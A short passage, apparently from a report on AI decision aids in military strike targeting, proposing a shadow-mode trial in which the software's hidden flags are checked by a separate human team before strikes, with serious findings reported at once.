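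A shadow mode like Penda's could be used to collect such figures before strike cells depend on the aid. The software would log its flags without showing them to the cell, and a separate team would investigate the flagged targets and a sample of unflagged ones. The team would have to work before each strike and report any serious finding at once, because people could die if a correct flag were withheld during the trial.
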